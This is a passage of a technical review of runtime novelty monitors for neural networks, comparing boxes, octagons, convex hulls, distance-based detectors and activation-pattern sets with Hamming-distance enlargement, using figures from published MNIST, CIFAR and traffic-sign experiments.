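A box around activation vectors can be as empty as a box around a ball, even though the vectors do not fill a ball evenly. Suppose 40 neurons have independent, normally distributed values and the designer records 6,000 vectors. The box's limits then lie about 3.7 standard deviations on either side of the mean, and the box rejects about 1.3% of known inputs. More than 99.9% of known inputs lie within 9 standard deviations of the centre, a region with less than a hundred-thousandth of the box's volume. With 512 such neurons and 500 vectors, the box rejects 87% of known inputs, yet almost all known inputs lie in a region with less than 10⁻⁵⁰ of the box's volume.

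A box contains even more empty space when its neurons depend on each other. If two neurons always rise and fall together, their values lie along a diagonal of the rectangle that their intervals define, and the rest of the rectangle is empty.

### Corners without training data

In *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022) examined what a network does with vectors from these empty regions. They define a corner of a box as the region where every neuron's value is within a small margin δ of one end of its interval. Choosing the lower or upper end for each of d neurons gives 2ᵈ corners, so a monitor with k boxes has k·2ᵈ corners. They call a corner supported if it contains at least one training vector, and unsupported otherwise.

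Their illustration has 11 training vectors and two boxes over two neurons, [0, 1] × [2, 3] and [2, 3] × [0, 1], with a margin of 0.15. Only three of the eight corners are supported, by the vectors (0.1, 2.9), (0.9, 2.1) and (2.1, 0.1). The vector (0.8, 2.8) is close to the upper right corner of the first box but outside the margin.

A box over 40 neurons has 2⁴⁰ corners, or about 10¹². The 60,000 training images of MNIST can support at most 60,000 of them, which is fewer than one in 18 million, so almost all corners are unsupported. The number supported is probably much smaller, because a vector supports a corner only if all 40 neurons are near an end of their intervals at once. If each margin held 10% of a neuron's values and the neurons were independent, the probability that a given vector supports any corner would be 0.2⁴⁰, or about 10⁻²⁸.

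Listing 10¹² corners one by one is infeasible, so Cheng, Wu and colleagues encoded each vector as a string of bits. With three bits per neuron, for example, 000 stands for the lower margin, 111 for the upper margin, and 001 and 011 for the two halves of the interval between them. They stored the strings of all training vectors in a binary decision diagram, a graph that represents a large set of bit strings compactly, and subtracted this set from the set of all corners. They then removed corners close to the training data, as measured by Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings differ. For a monitor with several boxes, they also discarded any corner well inside another box.

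The method was applied to the last hidden layers of two networks, one for MNIST with 40 neurons and one for German traffic signs with 84. For each network, 10 vectors were drawn uniformly at random from each of 1,000 unsupported corners and passed to the remaining layers. The MNIST network was highly confident about samples from many corners that differed from every training string in more than three bits. The monitor would also have accepted these samples, since they lie inside the box. Inputs that lead to such regions can exist, so it is a possible safety problem that the network is confident there and the monitor raises no warning.

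Cheng, Wu and colleagues then retrained the MNIST network to be uncertain in these corners. They froze every layer up to the monitored one, which kept the box valid, and trained the later layers on the training images' vectors with their correct labels and on the corner samples with a target of 1/10 for each of the ten digits. After retraining, the network's average confidence on the corner samples was 1/10. Accuracy fell from 99.34% to 99.24% on the training images and rose from 98.8% to 98.84% on the test images.

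The retraining leaves the box as empty as before, but it gives the designer a second warning signal, since a confidence near 1/10 now suggests that a vector comes from an empty corner. Cheng, Wu and colleagues report low confidence for the 1,000 corners they used in retraining, which are fewer than one in a billion of the box's corners, so it is uncertain how far the effect extends.

### Why empty volume does not measure misses

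Sampling evenly from a corner of the box is a useful test of the network, but the activation vectors of novel inputs are not evenly distributed. The trained layers produce these vectors, and they may map novel inputs to a small part of the box or entirely outside it. The box's volume would determine the miss rate only if novel vectors were spread evenly over a known region containing the box.

A huge, mostly empty box can still exclude every novel input. Suppose that known inputs give 39 neurons values from 0 to 100 and give a fortieth neuron values from 0 to 1. The box has a volume of 10⁷⁸, and almost all of it contains no training data. If all novel inputs raise the fortieth neuron to at least 2, they fall outside the box and the monitor rejects them.

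A monitor can miss every novel input even when its box is tiny. Suppose a network first converts each image to shades of grey, and known inputs give all 40 neurons values between 0 and 0.01, so the box has a volume of 10⁻⁸⁰. If the novel inputs are training images in new colours that produce the same greys, their activation vectors are identical to recorded ones. The monitor therefore accepts all of them, and would do the same with any tighter shape that still contains the recorded vectors.

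Evidence suggests that real novel inputs also gather in particular regions. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move away from the training data, a network's predictions often approach a constant, close to the best prediction it could make without seeing the input. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes a mechanism in which, in high dimensions, a sufficiently distant input drives the features to a region where the network outputs little more than its bias. It also notes that the outputs of regression networks can instead grow without limit if the architecture neither bounds them nor normalizes the layers.

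If the outputs grow without bound, at least one neuron in the last hidden layer must too, and it eventually crosses the box's upper limit for that neuron. If the neurons' values shrink towards zero, the box can exclude the input only if at least one neuron has a lower limit above zero.

Lower limits matter for less extreme inputs too. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue in *COSTARR* that existing methods for recognizing unknown classes detect novelty mainly by the absence of familiar features. In a ReLU layer, a missing feature shows up as a low value or a zero. But if even one recorded vector of a class has a zero for some neuron, the lower limit for that neuron is zero, and the box cannot detect the feature's absence. The zeros that reduce a box's false alarms thus also remove one of its ways of catching novel inputs. Rabinowitz and colleagues also argue that some evidence of novelty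 is lost after the hidden layer, where small weights suppress features that do little to distinguish the known classes. Their detector combines the features from before and after this weighting.

Inputs from known classes that are missing from the training set can also land in the empty space. In the toy network, no class A training vector lies near the upper left corner of the box, (0.30, 0.51). The input (0.63, 0.53) lands almost exactly there, although it is only 0.13 away from the training input (0.5, 0.5). A tighter shape that cuts off the corner would reject this input. That rejection could be correct or a false alarm, depending on what the input is, which we can't determine from the geometry.

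### Balls and octagons

A shape that follows the data more closely contains less empty space. Henzinger and colleagues tried balls and octagons as alternatives to boxes. An octagon keeps the limits of the box and adds limits on the sum and the difference of every pair of neurons. For class A in the toy example, the sum v₁ + v₂ ranges from 0.75 to 1.00 and the difference v₁ − v₂ from −0.15 to 0.04. These limits cut off three corners of the box, including the one at (0.30, 0.51), and remove about 20% of its area.

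An octagon over d neurons has 2d² limits, because it keeps the box's 2d limits and adds four for each of the d(d − 1)/2 pairs of neurons. For 40 neurons, that is 3,200 limits instead of 80. Each limit is the most extreme of n recorded values, so the counting argument for boxes still applies, and the bound on the false-alarm rate rises from 2d/(n + 1) to 2d²/(n + 1).

The method used for boxes, leaving out one of n + 1 vectors at a time, also gives bounds for other shapes. At most d + 1 of the vectors can fall outside the smallest ball containing the other n, because d + 1 vectors are enough to determine the ball. With the convex hull, all n + 1 vectors can fall outside the hull of the others.

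| Shape | Most vectors that can fall outside when left out | Bound on false alarms (d = 40, n = 6,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest ball | d + 1 | 0.7% |
| Box | 2d | 1.3% |
| Octagon | 2d² | 53% |
| Convex hull | n + 1 | 100% |

These are upper bounds, and the octagon's actual rate will be lower if the same few inputs cross many of its limits. But they show how quickly the amount of data needed can grow as the shape gets tighter.

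The ball has the lowest bound but is often a poor monitor because it has the same radius in every direction. If one neuron's values span an interval of length 20 and the others span intervals of length 1, the ball needs a radius of at least 10, so it accepts values of the other neurons far outside their intervals. Unlike with a box, rescaling a neuron can change which activations a ball accepts. Henzinger and colleagues found balls too coarse to be effective, which they attribute to the neurons' different ranges.

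An experiment on MNIST compared balls, octagons and boxes on the last hidden layer, and also tested boxes on four layers. The boxes on four layers detected more novel inputs than the octagons on one layer and raised fewer false warnings. They also took 2 seconds, compared with 121 for the octagons. Checking an octagon in d dimensions takes time proportional to d², while checking a box takes time proportional to d.

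This result is a good practical argument for boxes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of shape, because the four-layer monitor also uses more information. On the same layer and the same clusters, an octagon must detect at least as many novel inputs as a box, because the octagon lies inside the box. In Henzinger and colleagues' experiments, adding layers improved detection more for the computing time than adding diagonal limits did. The lower number of false warnings is also plausible, because four layers of boxes have fewer limits than one 40-neuron octagon if the layers contain fewer than 1,600 neurons in total.

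### Convex hulls in high dimensions

The convex hull is the tightest convex shape around the recorded vectors, so it removes as much empty space as any convex abstraction can. In the toy example, the hull of class A is a triangle with 41% of the box's area. In two dimensions, a hull also has a low false-alarm rate once there is enough data, because few of the recorded vectors are corners of it, but in high dimensions nearly all of them can be corners.

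Bárány and Füredi proved a theorem in 1988 about n points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the probability that none of the points lies in the hull of the others tends to one if n is below 2^(d/2)/d, and to zero if n is above d·2^(d/2) (summarized in Bárány, 2001). For d = 40 the two thresholds are about 26,000 and 42 million, but these are only a rough guide because the theorem describes a limit. Below the lower threshold, practically every vector would fall outside the hull of the others, so a hull monitor would reject practically every new known input. MNIST has only about 6,000 training images per digit, which is below that threshold.

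Above the theorem's upper threshold, at least one point probably lies in the hull of the others, but most may still lie outside. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) restates the theorem incorrectly, claiming that a new point is almost certain to land in the hull once n exceeds 2^(d/2)/d.

The share of the body that the hull fills on average matters for a monitor because it is the probability that a new evenly distributed point lands in the hull. Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz (2020), in *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes*, collect the known thresholds for how many points bring this share close to one. A cube needs about 2.14ᵈ points and a ball about d^(d/2), which grows faster than any exponential. They prove that exponentially many points are necessary and sufficient for a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle.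 At d = 40, the threshold is about 1.6 × 10¹³ points for the cube and about 10³² for the ball.

By comparison, a box over 40 neurons needs about 8,000 vectors for an average false-alarm rate of 1%, and this number grows only linearly with the number of neurons. A high-confidence guarantee increases it by at most a logarithmic factor.

Real activation vectors behave much as the theory predicts. Balestriero and colleagues took a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, picked 10, 20 or 30 of its 512 features at random, and measured how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images.

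| Dataset | Training images | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50,000 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 50,000 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 1 million | 90% | 26% | 1% |

A monitor using the hull of 30 features would therefore reject nearly every known CIFAR image. For a box over the same features and the same 50,000 images, the bound on the average false-alarm rate is 0.12%. This bound should apply well to CIFAR and MNIST because the network was not trained on either dataset, so their training images were as new to it as their test images.

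Accepting vectors near the hull, as well as those inside it, would reduce the false alarms. However, *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that CIFAR-10 test images lie outside the training hull by about 27% of its diameter. Adding a margin of that size around a 40-dimensional ball multiplies its volume by about 30 million, so the hull would lose much of its tightness.

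Another convex shape would not solve the problem in general either. *Learning convex bodies is hard* (2009) proves that approximating an unknown convex body from random points inside it, by any method, takes at least 2^(c√(d/ε)) points, for some constant c, if the mismatch in volume may be at most a fraction ε of the body. A box avoids this requirement because it only has to cover most of the data and may include any amount of empty space.

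### Curved data in few dimensions

The problem may be easier than the number of neurons suggests, because a layer's vectors can lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022), networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 had 128 neurons in the layer before the output. Bonnasse-Gahot trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each vector to a few numbers and reconstructs it, and passed the reconstructed vectors to the classifier. Eight numbers, and in some cases four, were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy. In these compressed coordinates, most test inputs lay inside the hull of the training data.

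This is consistent with the results of Balestriero and colleagues, which concern the original coordinates. Suppose that two neurons respond to a single underlying quantity, each most strongly at a different value of it. As the quantity changes, the activation vector moves along a curve. Any new vector between two training points on the curve lies off the straight line joining them, and therefore outside their hull, even though its underlying quantity lies between theirs. Balestriero and colleagues found in simulations that even a one-dimensional curve needs exponentially many points if it bends through many dimensions. The number needed depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the data. When they placed the data in a flat four-dimensional space, adding more coordinates made no difference.

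A designer could build the hull in the compressed coordinates and keep false alarms low. But the autoencoder learns to reproduce only vectors like those in the training data, and a novel vector far from the surface might get ordinary coordinates. The monitor would therefore also have to check how well the autoencoder reconstructs each vector, which adds another threshold and another network to trust. Bonnasse-Gahot also found that closeness to the training vectors predicted correct classification better than being inside the hull did.

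### Ellipsoids and nearest neighbours

Two families of detectors follow the data more closely than a box without computing a hull. Mahalanobis detectors measure the distance to each class's mean, scaled by the features' covariance, so their accepted regions are ellipsoids that can tilt along the diagonals. Nearest-neighbour detectors store training vectors and accept inputs close enough to some of them. Their accepted regions can follow a curved surface, but they need more memory as the stored data grows.

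Yahiaoui and colleagues compared both with boxes on standard benchmarks. In their method, each class has several boxes, and an input's anomaly score is its number of violations. The table gives AUROC values for the version that uses only the layer before the output, which the other two kinds of detector also typically use. AUROC is the probability that a random novel input receives a higher anomaly score than a random known one, so 50% is chance. "Far" novel inputs come from clearly different datasets, such as house numbers and textures, and "near" ones come from similar collections of photographs.

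| Detector | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes, one layer | 92.5% | 90.0% | 83.5% | 79.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 89.7% | 84.2% | 69.4% | 58.7% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 92.2% | 89.8% | 82.9% | 80.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 93.0% | 90.6% | 82.4% | 80.2% |

Boxes and nearest neighbours differ by at most about one percentage point, although the regions they accept have very different shapes. The basic Mahalanobis detector does much worse, especially on CIFAR-100. It assumes that each class's vectors are roughly normally distributed and vary in similar ways across classes. Yahiaoui and colleagues note that this may not hold in deep networks. The improved "relative" version performs about as well as the boxes.

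On these benchmarks, the empty space in the boxes does little measurable harm. The boxes also need less memory than nearest neighbours. Storing the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training vectors with 512 features each takes 25.6 million numbers, while storing about 70 boxes for each of the ten classes takes roughly 0.7 million.

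## Sets of on/off patterns

A set of activation patterns can record that two neurons never switch on together, which a box cannot. Suppose a class has recorded vectors such as (0, 0.8) and (0.8, 0), but none in which both neurons are on. The box accepts (0.7, 0.7), while the pattern set rejects it because no training input produced the pattern 11. But the pattern set ignores how large a value is, so it accepts (0, 50), which has the familiar pattern 01. The box rejects that vector, so neither abstraction is coarser than the other.

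### The chance of an unseen pattern

A basic pattern monitor accepts an input only if its pattern exactly matches one stored for the predicted class. The false-alarm rate is therefore the probability that a new known input has a pattern that is not among those stored. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass.

The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is N₁/n, where n is the number of recorded vectors and N₁ is the number of patterns that occur exactly once among them. The leave-one-out argument for boxes also explains this estimate. If we remove each of n + 1 exchangeable vectors in turn, the removed vector's pattern is unseen exactly when no other vector shares it. The average false-alarm rate is therefore the average number of patterns that occur exactly once among n + 1 vectors, divided by n + 1.

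For a small example, take 20 training inputs and four neurons.

| Pattern | Inputs |
|---|---|
| 1100 | 9 |
| 1110 | 5 |
| 0100 | 3 |
| 1000 | 1 |
| 1111 | 1 |
| 0011 | 1 |

The record contains only 6 of the 16 possible patterns, but the false-alarm rate depends on how often the missing patterns occur, not how many there are. Three of the six recorded patterns occur once, so the estimated false-alarm rate is 3/20, or 15%. The six patterns therefore account for an estimated 85% of known inputs.

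Forty neurons have 2⁴⁰ possible on/off patterns, or about 1.1 × 10¹². If each neuron were on half the time, independently of the others, all patterns would be equally likely. The 6,000 training images of an MNIST digit would then cover at most one pattern in 183 million, and the monitor would reject almost every input.

Cheng and colleagues' monitor for a 40-neuron layer rejected only 7.66% of the MNIST validation images. More than 92% of new images therefore exactly matched the pattern of some training image of the predicted class, so real patterns must be heavily concentrated. We can get a sense of how heavily from a simple model in which the neurons are still independent, but each has a usual state for the class and departs from it on 1.5% of images. In this model, 55% of images have the most common pattern and another 33% differ from it in one neuron. After 6,000 images, the missing mass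 is about 6.8%, close to the measured 7.66%.

Like the bounds for boxes, the estimate depends on exchangeability. If training has made the patterns of the training images more uniform than those of new images, N₁/n will be too low.

### Why so few patterns occur

Part of the explanation is that a network cannot produce most patterns. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, study the regions of input space in which every neuron of a network keeps the same on/off state. Each pattern that occurs corresponds to one such region. For a network with N neurons, m input numbers and random weights, they prove that the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most

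(TN)ᵐ / m! if N ≥ m, and 2ᴺ if N ≤ m,

where T depends on the sizes of the gradients and the spread of the biases. With few inputs, the number of patterns thus grows as a power of the number of neurons, not exponentially, and adding depth does not change this.

Their experiments agree with the theorem. In networks trained on MNIST, they counted the regions in flat two-dimensional slices of the input space through the origin and two training images. The count began near N²/2 and changed little during training. They also trained a network with 96 neurons to memorize random labels for points in a plane, a task where having many regions helps. The predicted count at the start was 96²/2, or 4,608, and training increased the number of regions only by a small factor, although 96 neurons have about 8 × 10²⁸ possible on/off patterns.

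The theorem does not by itself explain the MNIST result. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and for a 40-neuron layer with that many inputs the bound is simply 2⁴⁰. The missing ingredient is that images of a digit vary in far fewer than 784 ways. Each neuron in a layer switches on at a hyperplane, a flat boundary in the space of the previous layer's values. If those values lie in a flat space of r dimensions, 40 boundaries divide it into at most

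C(40, 0) + C(40, 1) + … + C(40, r)

pieces, each with its own pattern. That is 821 patterns for r = 2, about 102,000 for r = 4 and about 100 million for r = 8. Even the last figure is less than one ten-thousandth of 2⁴⁰. Eight is a realistic number given Bonnasse-Gahot's results, but the vectors there lie on a curved surface, for which the flat count is only a guide.

*Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (Tiwari and Konidaris, 2023) extends the theory to curved surfaces. For data on an r-dimensional surface, it bounds the density of points where r switching boundaries meet by C(N, r) times a constant to the power r. The exponent is again the dimension of the data, not the number of pixels, although the constant depends on the shape of the surface. The theorems concern networks with random weights, so applying them to a trained network assumes that training does not greatly change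 the results, as Hanin and Rolnick found in their experiments.

A limited number of possible patterns does not guarantee good coverage. If 100 million patterns were equally common, 6,000 images would cover almost none of them. Images must also concentrate in a few patterns, and whether they do depends on the layer's width and position.

*Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2021) measures this crowding with a redundancy ratio, r = (n − m)/n, where m is the number of different patterns among n images. The ratio also gives a lower bound on N₁, the number of images with a pattern of their own. Every shared pattern covers at least two images, so N₁ + 2(m − N₁) ≤ n, which gives N₁/n ≥ 1 − 2r. In networks with one hidden layer trained on MNIST, the ratio fell from nearly 1 to almost 0 as the layer became wider. In networks with five hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10,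 the ratio for patterns covering all the layers was only about 0.1 even at the narrowest widths. At least about 80% of training images therefore had a pattern of their own, so exact matching would reject roughly 80% or more of new images.

He and colleagues also compared single layers in a CIFAR-10 network with 40 neurons in each of its five hidden layers. In the first layer, almost every image had a unique pattern, and images shared patterns more often in layers closer to the output. This helps explain the low false-alarm rate on MNIST, where Cheng and colleagues monitored the last of six hidden layers. A monitor on the same number of neurons in an early layer might have rejected nearly every input.

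### Enlarging the set by Hamming distance

To reduce false alarms, Cheng and colleagues choose a radius γ and accept every pattern within Hamming distance γ of at least one stored pattern for the predicted class, so γ = 0 means exact matching. Each stored pattern becomes the centre of a Hamming ball, which contains

C(d, 0) + C(d, 1) + … + C(d, γ)

patterns. For 40 neurons, the ball holds 41 patterns at γ = 1 and 821 at γ = 2.

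A larger radius gives a coarser monitor. Adding a neuron while keeping γ fixed makes the monitor finer, as it does for a box, because the extra bit can increase the distance to each stored pattern but never reduce it.

Cheng and colleagues build the enlarged set with a binary decision diagram by letting one bit of each pattern at a time take either value. Starting from 001, doing this for the first, second and third bits adds 101, 011 and 000. Repeating the operation γ times gives the full ball. Checking a pattern takes time at most proportional to the number of neurons, regardless of the set's size, but these diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes an alternative by Olber and colleagues, who store the patterns in an array and use a graphics processor to count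 the differing bits for all of them in parallel. Because this method doesn't list the ball, the designer can change γ without rebuilding anything.

Cheng and colleagues tested radii on two networks. For MNIST they monitored all 40 neurons of the last hidden layer, with a pattern set for each digit. For German traffic signs they built a monitor only for the stop sign, using the 21 of 84 neurons with the most influence on that class's output.

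| Dataset | Network's error rate | γ | Images flagged | Share of flagged images that the network misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.19% | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| MNIST | 1.19% | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| MNIST | 1.19% | 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% |
| Traffic signs | 3.27% | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| Traffic signs | 3.27% | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| Traffic signs | 3.27% | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| Traffic signs | 3.27% | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

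The last column shows that enlargement makes warnings more likely to point to real errors, but it leaves out the errors that the monitor no longer catches. We can recover these for MNIST. At γ = 0, for example, 7.66% × 10.70% = 0.82% of all images were both flagged and misclassified. The network misclassified 1.19% of all images, so the monitor caught 69% of the errors. The percentages fit a validation set of 10,000 images, 119 of them misclassified, which gives the following counts.

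| γ | Patterns per ball | Misclassified images flagged | Correctly classified images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 82 of 119 (69%) | 684 of 9,881 (6.9%) |
| 1 | 41 | 44 of 119 (37%) | 157 of 9,881 (1.6%) |
| 2 | 821 | 19 of 119 (16%) | 41 of 9,881 (0.4%) |

Raising γ from 0 to 1 removes 527 false alarms but makes the monitor miss 38 more errors, a ratio of about 14 to 1. Raising it to 2 removes another 116 false alarms but makes the monitor miss another 25 errors, a ratio of less than 5 to 1. Whether either increase is worthwhile depends on how harmful false alarms and missed errors are. At γ = 2 the monitor raises few alarms, but it misses five of every six errors.

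The model with independent neurons matched the measured false-alarm rate at γ = 0, but it predicts rates of about 0.5% at γ = 1 and 0.03% at γ = 2, where the measured rates are 1.6% and 0.4%. When a digit's pattern departs from the familiar ones, several neurons tend to change together, so a small radius removes fewer false alarms than the model predicts.

All of the detected errors are misclassified digits, so the results don't include a miss rate for inputs from classes absent from the training data. A badly written 4 that the network classifies as a 9 may or may not resemble the training images of 9 more closely than a letter or a photograph would.

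The same calculation fails for the traffic signs. At γ = 0 it implies that 3.33% of all images were both flagged and misclassified, but the network misclassified only 3.27% in total. This is probably because the error rate covers all 43 classes, while the other columns cover only stop signs. Those columns are consistent with a set of 240 images, in which the monitor flagged 79 images at γ = 0 (8 of them misclassified) and 11 at γ = 3 (6 of them misclassified). If so, enlargement removed 66 of 71 false alarms and lost only two detected errors, but such small numbers are weak evidence for a general rule.

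### When enlargement accepts nearly everything

In the small example above, γ = 1 is already too large, because the six stored patterns and their one-bit neighbours make up all 16 patterns on four neurons. The monitor therefore accepts every input, so it raises no false alarms but also detects nothing.

The stop-sign monitor may be closer to this state than its results suggest. Its 21 neurons have 2²¹ possible patterns, or about 2.1 million, and a ball of radius 3 contains 1 + 21 + 210 + 1,330 = 1,562 of them. The standard training set has 780 stop signs. If each stop sign had a different pattern and no two balls overlapped, the monitor would accept 780 × 1,562 patterns, or 58% of the total.

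The true share is lower because stop signs share patterns and neighbouring balls overlap. The Good–Turing estimate gives a tighter bound. If the 33% of images flagged at γ = 0 reflects the missing mass, about 257 training images have a pattern that no other training image has. Each pattern among the other 523 images occurs at least twice, so there are at most about 518 different patterns. Their balls cover at most 39% of all possible patterns. By comparison, the balls of radius 2 around 6,000 MNIST patterns cover at most one pattern in 220,000. The stop-sign set can exclude much less because it uses 21 neurons instead of 40 and a radius of 3 instead of 2.

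*TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) reports this problem in an early design for a hardware monitor. The design summarized eight measurements of a network's behaviour, such as its average activation and its confidence, in a learned 24-bit code. It stored five typical codes and accepted any code within a fixed Hamming distance of one of them. Keeping false alarms low required a distance of 10, but 27.1% of all 24-bit codes lie within that distance of any given code, so the five stored codes could cover most of the space. Sateesan and Dushku found no distance that usefully separated normal from abnormal behaviour, and abandoned the design. The same counting applies to on/off patterns of neurons, although the bits in this code do not represent individual neurons.

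A monitor's miss rate can differ from the share of patterns it accepts, just as it can differ from a box's volume. He et al. fed random inputs to networks trained on MNIST and found a redundancy ratio above 0.8, which means fewer than one pattern for every five inputs. They suggest that training divides the input space finely near the data and leaves large regions elsewhere. When many novel inputs share patterns like this, the miss rate can depend on a handful of patterns. If the stored set or its enlargement includes the most common ones, the monitor misses a large share of these inputs, even if the set is small. In the toy network, for example, the distant input (10, −4.4) shares the pattern 01 with three training inputs of class B.

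### Choosing the radius

Cheng and colleagues choose γ with a validation set, a collection of labelled images that were not used to build the monitor and should resemble the images it will check in use. They start at γ = 0 and gradually increase the radius, recording at each step how many images the monitor flags and how many of those the network misclassified. They stop when the monitor leaves most images unflagged and those it does flag are reasonably likely to be misclassified. On this basis they highlight γ = 2 for MNIST and γ = 3 for the stop sign.

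The rule has no fixed cutoff, and it can favour too large a radius. In both experiments, the share of flagged images that were misclassified rose with each increase in radius, so a designer who looked only at this share would keep enlarging the set while the monitor caught fewer errors. Recording the share of all errors that the monitor flags, as in the second MNIST table, would show this decline.

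The share also becomes harder to estimate as warnings become rare. At γ = 2 on MNIST, it is calculated from 60 flagged images, so its 95% confidence interval is about 21% to 44%. For the stop sign at γ = 3, the interval is about 28% to 79%, if the count of 11 flagged images is right.

Validation images from known classes also cannot show how many novel inputs a larger radius accepts. Cheng and colleagues assume that the distribution stays the same when they apply the share of errors from validation to operation. A monitor for novel inputs is meant for situations where that assumption fails.

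The designer can roughly estimate the false-alarm rate without a validation set. The estimate is the share of recorded vectors whose pattern is not within γ bits of the pattern of any other recorded vector of the same class. For γ = 0, this is the Good–Turing estimate. The estimate is likely to be too low if the network has fitted its training data closely.

### Several bits per neuron

A single on/off bit cannot distinguish a value of 0.01 from 100. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) uses two bits per neuron to record which of four intervals contains its value. The designer chooses the three thresholds that separate the intervals, which are coded 00, 01, 10 and 11 from lowest to highest. The monitor reduces to a box if the lowest threshold is −∞ and the other two are the neuron's recorded minimum and maximum, because every training value then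 has the code 10. It reduces to on/off patterns if only the middle threshold is finite.

The number of possible codes for 40 neurons rises from 2⁴⁰ to 4⁴⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. If zero remains one of the thresholds, each on/off pattern splits into several finer ones. An input that matches a stored fine pattern also matches the corresponding on/off pattern, so the finer monitor rejects everything the original rejects, and usually more. The number of patterns seen only once cannot fall.

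The increase can be large. Suppose that 600 training images share an on/off pattern in which ten neurons are on, and that adding one threshold per neuron splits the values of each of these ten in half, independently of the others. The original pattern then divides into 1,024 equally likely patterns, and a new image with the original pattern has about a 56% chance of having one that no training image has. Exact matching on the original bits would always accept this image, but the finer monitor can reject unusually large or small values that the on/off bits don't record.

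Such a set can be enlarged by Hamming distance, but Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan note that the distance no longer has a physical interpretation when each neuron has several bits. The neighbouring intervals 01 and 10 differ in two bits, while 00 and 10 differ in only one, although 01 lies between them. A radius of 1 would therefore allow a neuron to move from 00 to 10 but not from 01 to 10. A thermometer code avoids this by using one bit per threshold, which is 1 if the value exceeds that threshold. The four intervals become 000, 001, 011 and 111, and the Hamming distance between two codes is the number of thresholds between their intervals.

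Adding thresholds makes a monitor finer only if they are in the right places. Sateesan and Dushku first divided each measurement into 16 equally common ranges, with thresholds from the 6.25th to the 93.75th percentile. Their monitor accepted values between roughly the 0.06th and 99.94th percentiles, so all 15 thresholds lay inside the accepted range. Each class had a single stored pattern that could leave bits unspecified. To accept the whole range, the pattern had to leave every bit unspecified, so the monitor accepted every possible input. They fixed this by moving the thresholds to the limits of the accepted ranges.

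### Hamming distance and similarity between inputs

Enlargement assumes that a pattern a few bits from a familiar one probably comes from a similar input. Some evidence supports this. He and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour method to classify MNIST images from the patterns of five convolutional networks, with accuracies between 98.6% and 99.5%. Images of the same digit therefore tend to have similar patterns. But these images were all digits, and a monitor also has to handle inputs that belong to none of the classes.

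In *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks*, Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues (2025) found a way the assumption can fail. They moved along a straight line from one input to another and recorded the activation pattern at each step. The ordinary distance from the starting point increases all the way, but the Hamming distance from the starting pattern sometimes decreases, which they call folding. It cannot occur with a single hidden layer, where a straight line crosses each neuron's flat boundary at most once, so a bit that has changed never changes back. In deeper networks the boundaries bend, and a line can cross the same one twice. They observed folding on paths between MNIST digits, and on more of these paths in larger networks.

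*The Space Between*, a follow-up by Lewandowski, Heinzl and colleagues (2025), includes a path with the patterns 000, 111 and 001. The last point is farthest from the start in input space, but its pattern differs from the first by only one bit. A monitor that has stored 000 and uses γ = 1 would accept the last point and reject the middle one. Their measure of folding is one minus the largest Hamming distance from the start divided by the total number of bit changes along the path. This path scores 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, while a path without folding scores 0.

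The follow-up interprets folding as a sign that the network has learned symmetries in the data, such as the one between an image and its reflection, and reports that folding increases with depth in networks that generalize well. It may therefore be correct for the network to treat two distant inputs similarly when their patterns are similar.

Yahiaoui and colleagues rely on a related interpretation when they group training data by Hamming distance before building boxes. Within one activation pattern of the whole network, the output is a linear function of the input. Changing a few bits changes only a few terms of that function, so inputs with similar patterns undergo similar computations even if the inputs are far apart. On this interpretation, Hamming distance is a reasonable measure of whether the network's computation resembles its computations on the training data, but not of whether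 the input resembles the training inputs. The argument is weaker for a monitor that reads only the last hidden layer, because earlier layers may be in quite different states.

Hamming distance can also exaggerate small differences. If several neurons are close to their thresholds, a slight change in lighting can flip all of them. Tiwari and Konidaris prove that in a network with random weights, the average distance from a data point to the nearest switching boundary is at least a constant divided by the number of neurons, a lower bound that shrinks as the network grows.

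Cheng's method addresses this problem by enlarging the set only where a small change in the input could flip a bit. For each training input, it calculates limits on every monitored neuron's value when each input number, or each value in a chosen earlier layer, changes by up to Δ. The bit stays fixed unless the limits lie on opposite sides of the threshold, in which case the monitor accepts either value. A training input with ten of these undecided bits contributes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, slightly more than a ball of radius 2 over 40 neurons. But in these patterns all ten undecided bits can change at once, while the others stay fixed.

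The monitor then always accepts any input within Δ of a training input, which no Hamming radius can guarantee. The computed bounds are conservative, so they may leave more bits undecided than necessary, and a large enough Δ would leave all of them undecided.

Cheng tested the method in a laboratory on a network that steers a vehicle around a track using camera images. It reduced false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125%, while the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. The method also works for boxes, so this result is not specific to pattern sets. Some of the other monitors Cheng tried had no false alarms but hardly ever raised a warning.

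## Counting violations and setting the threshold

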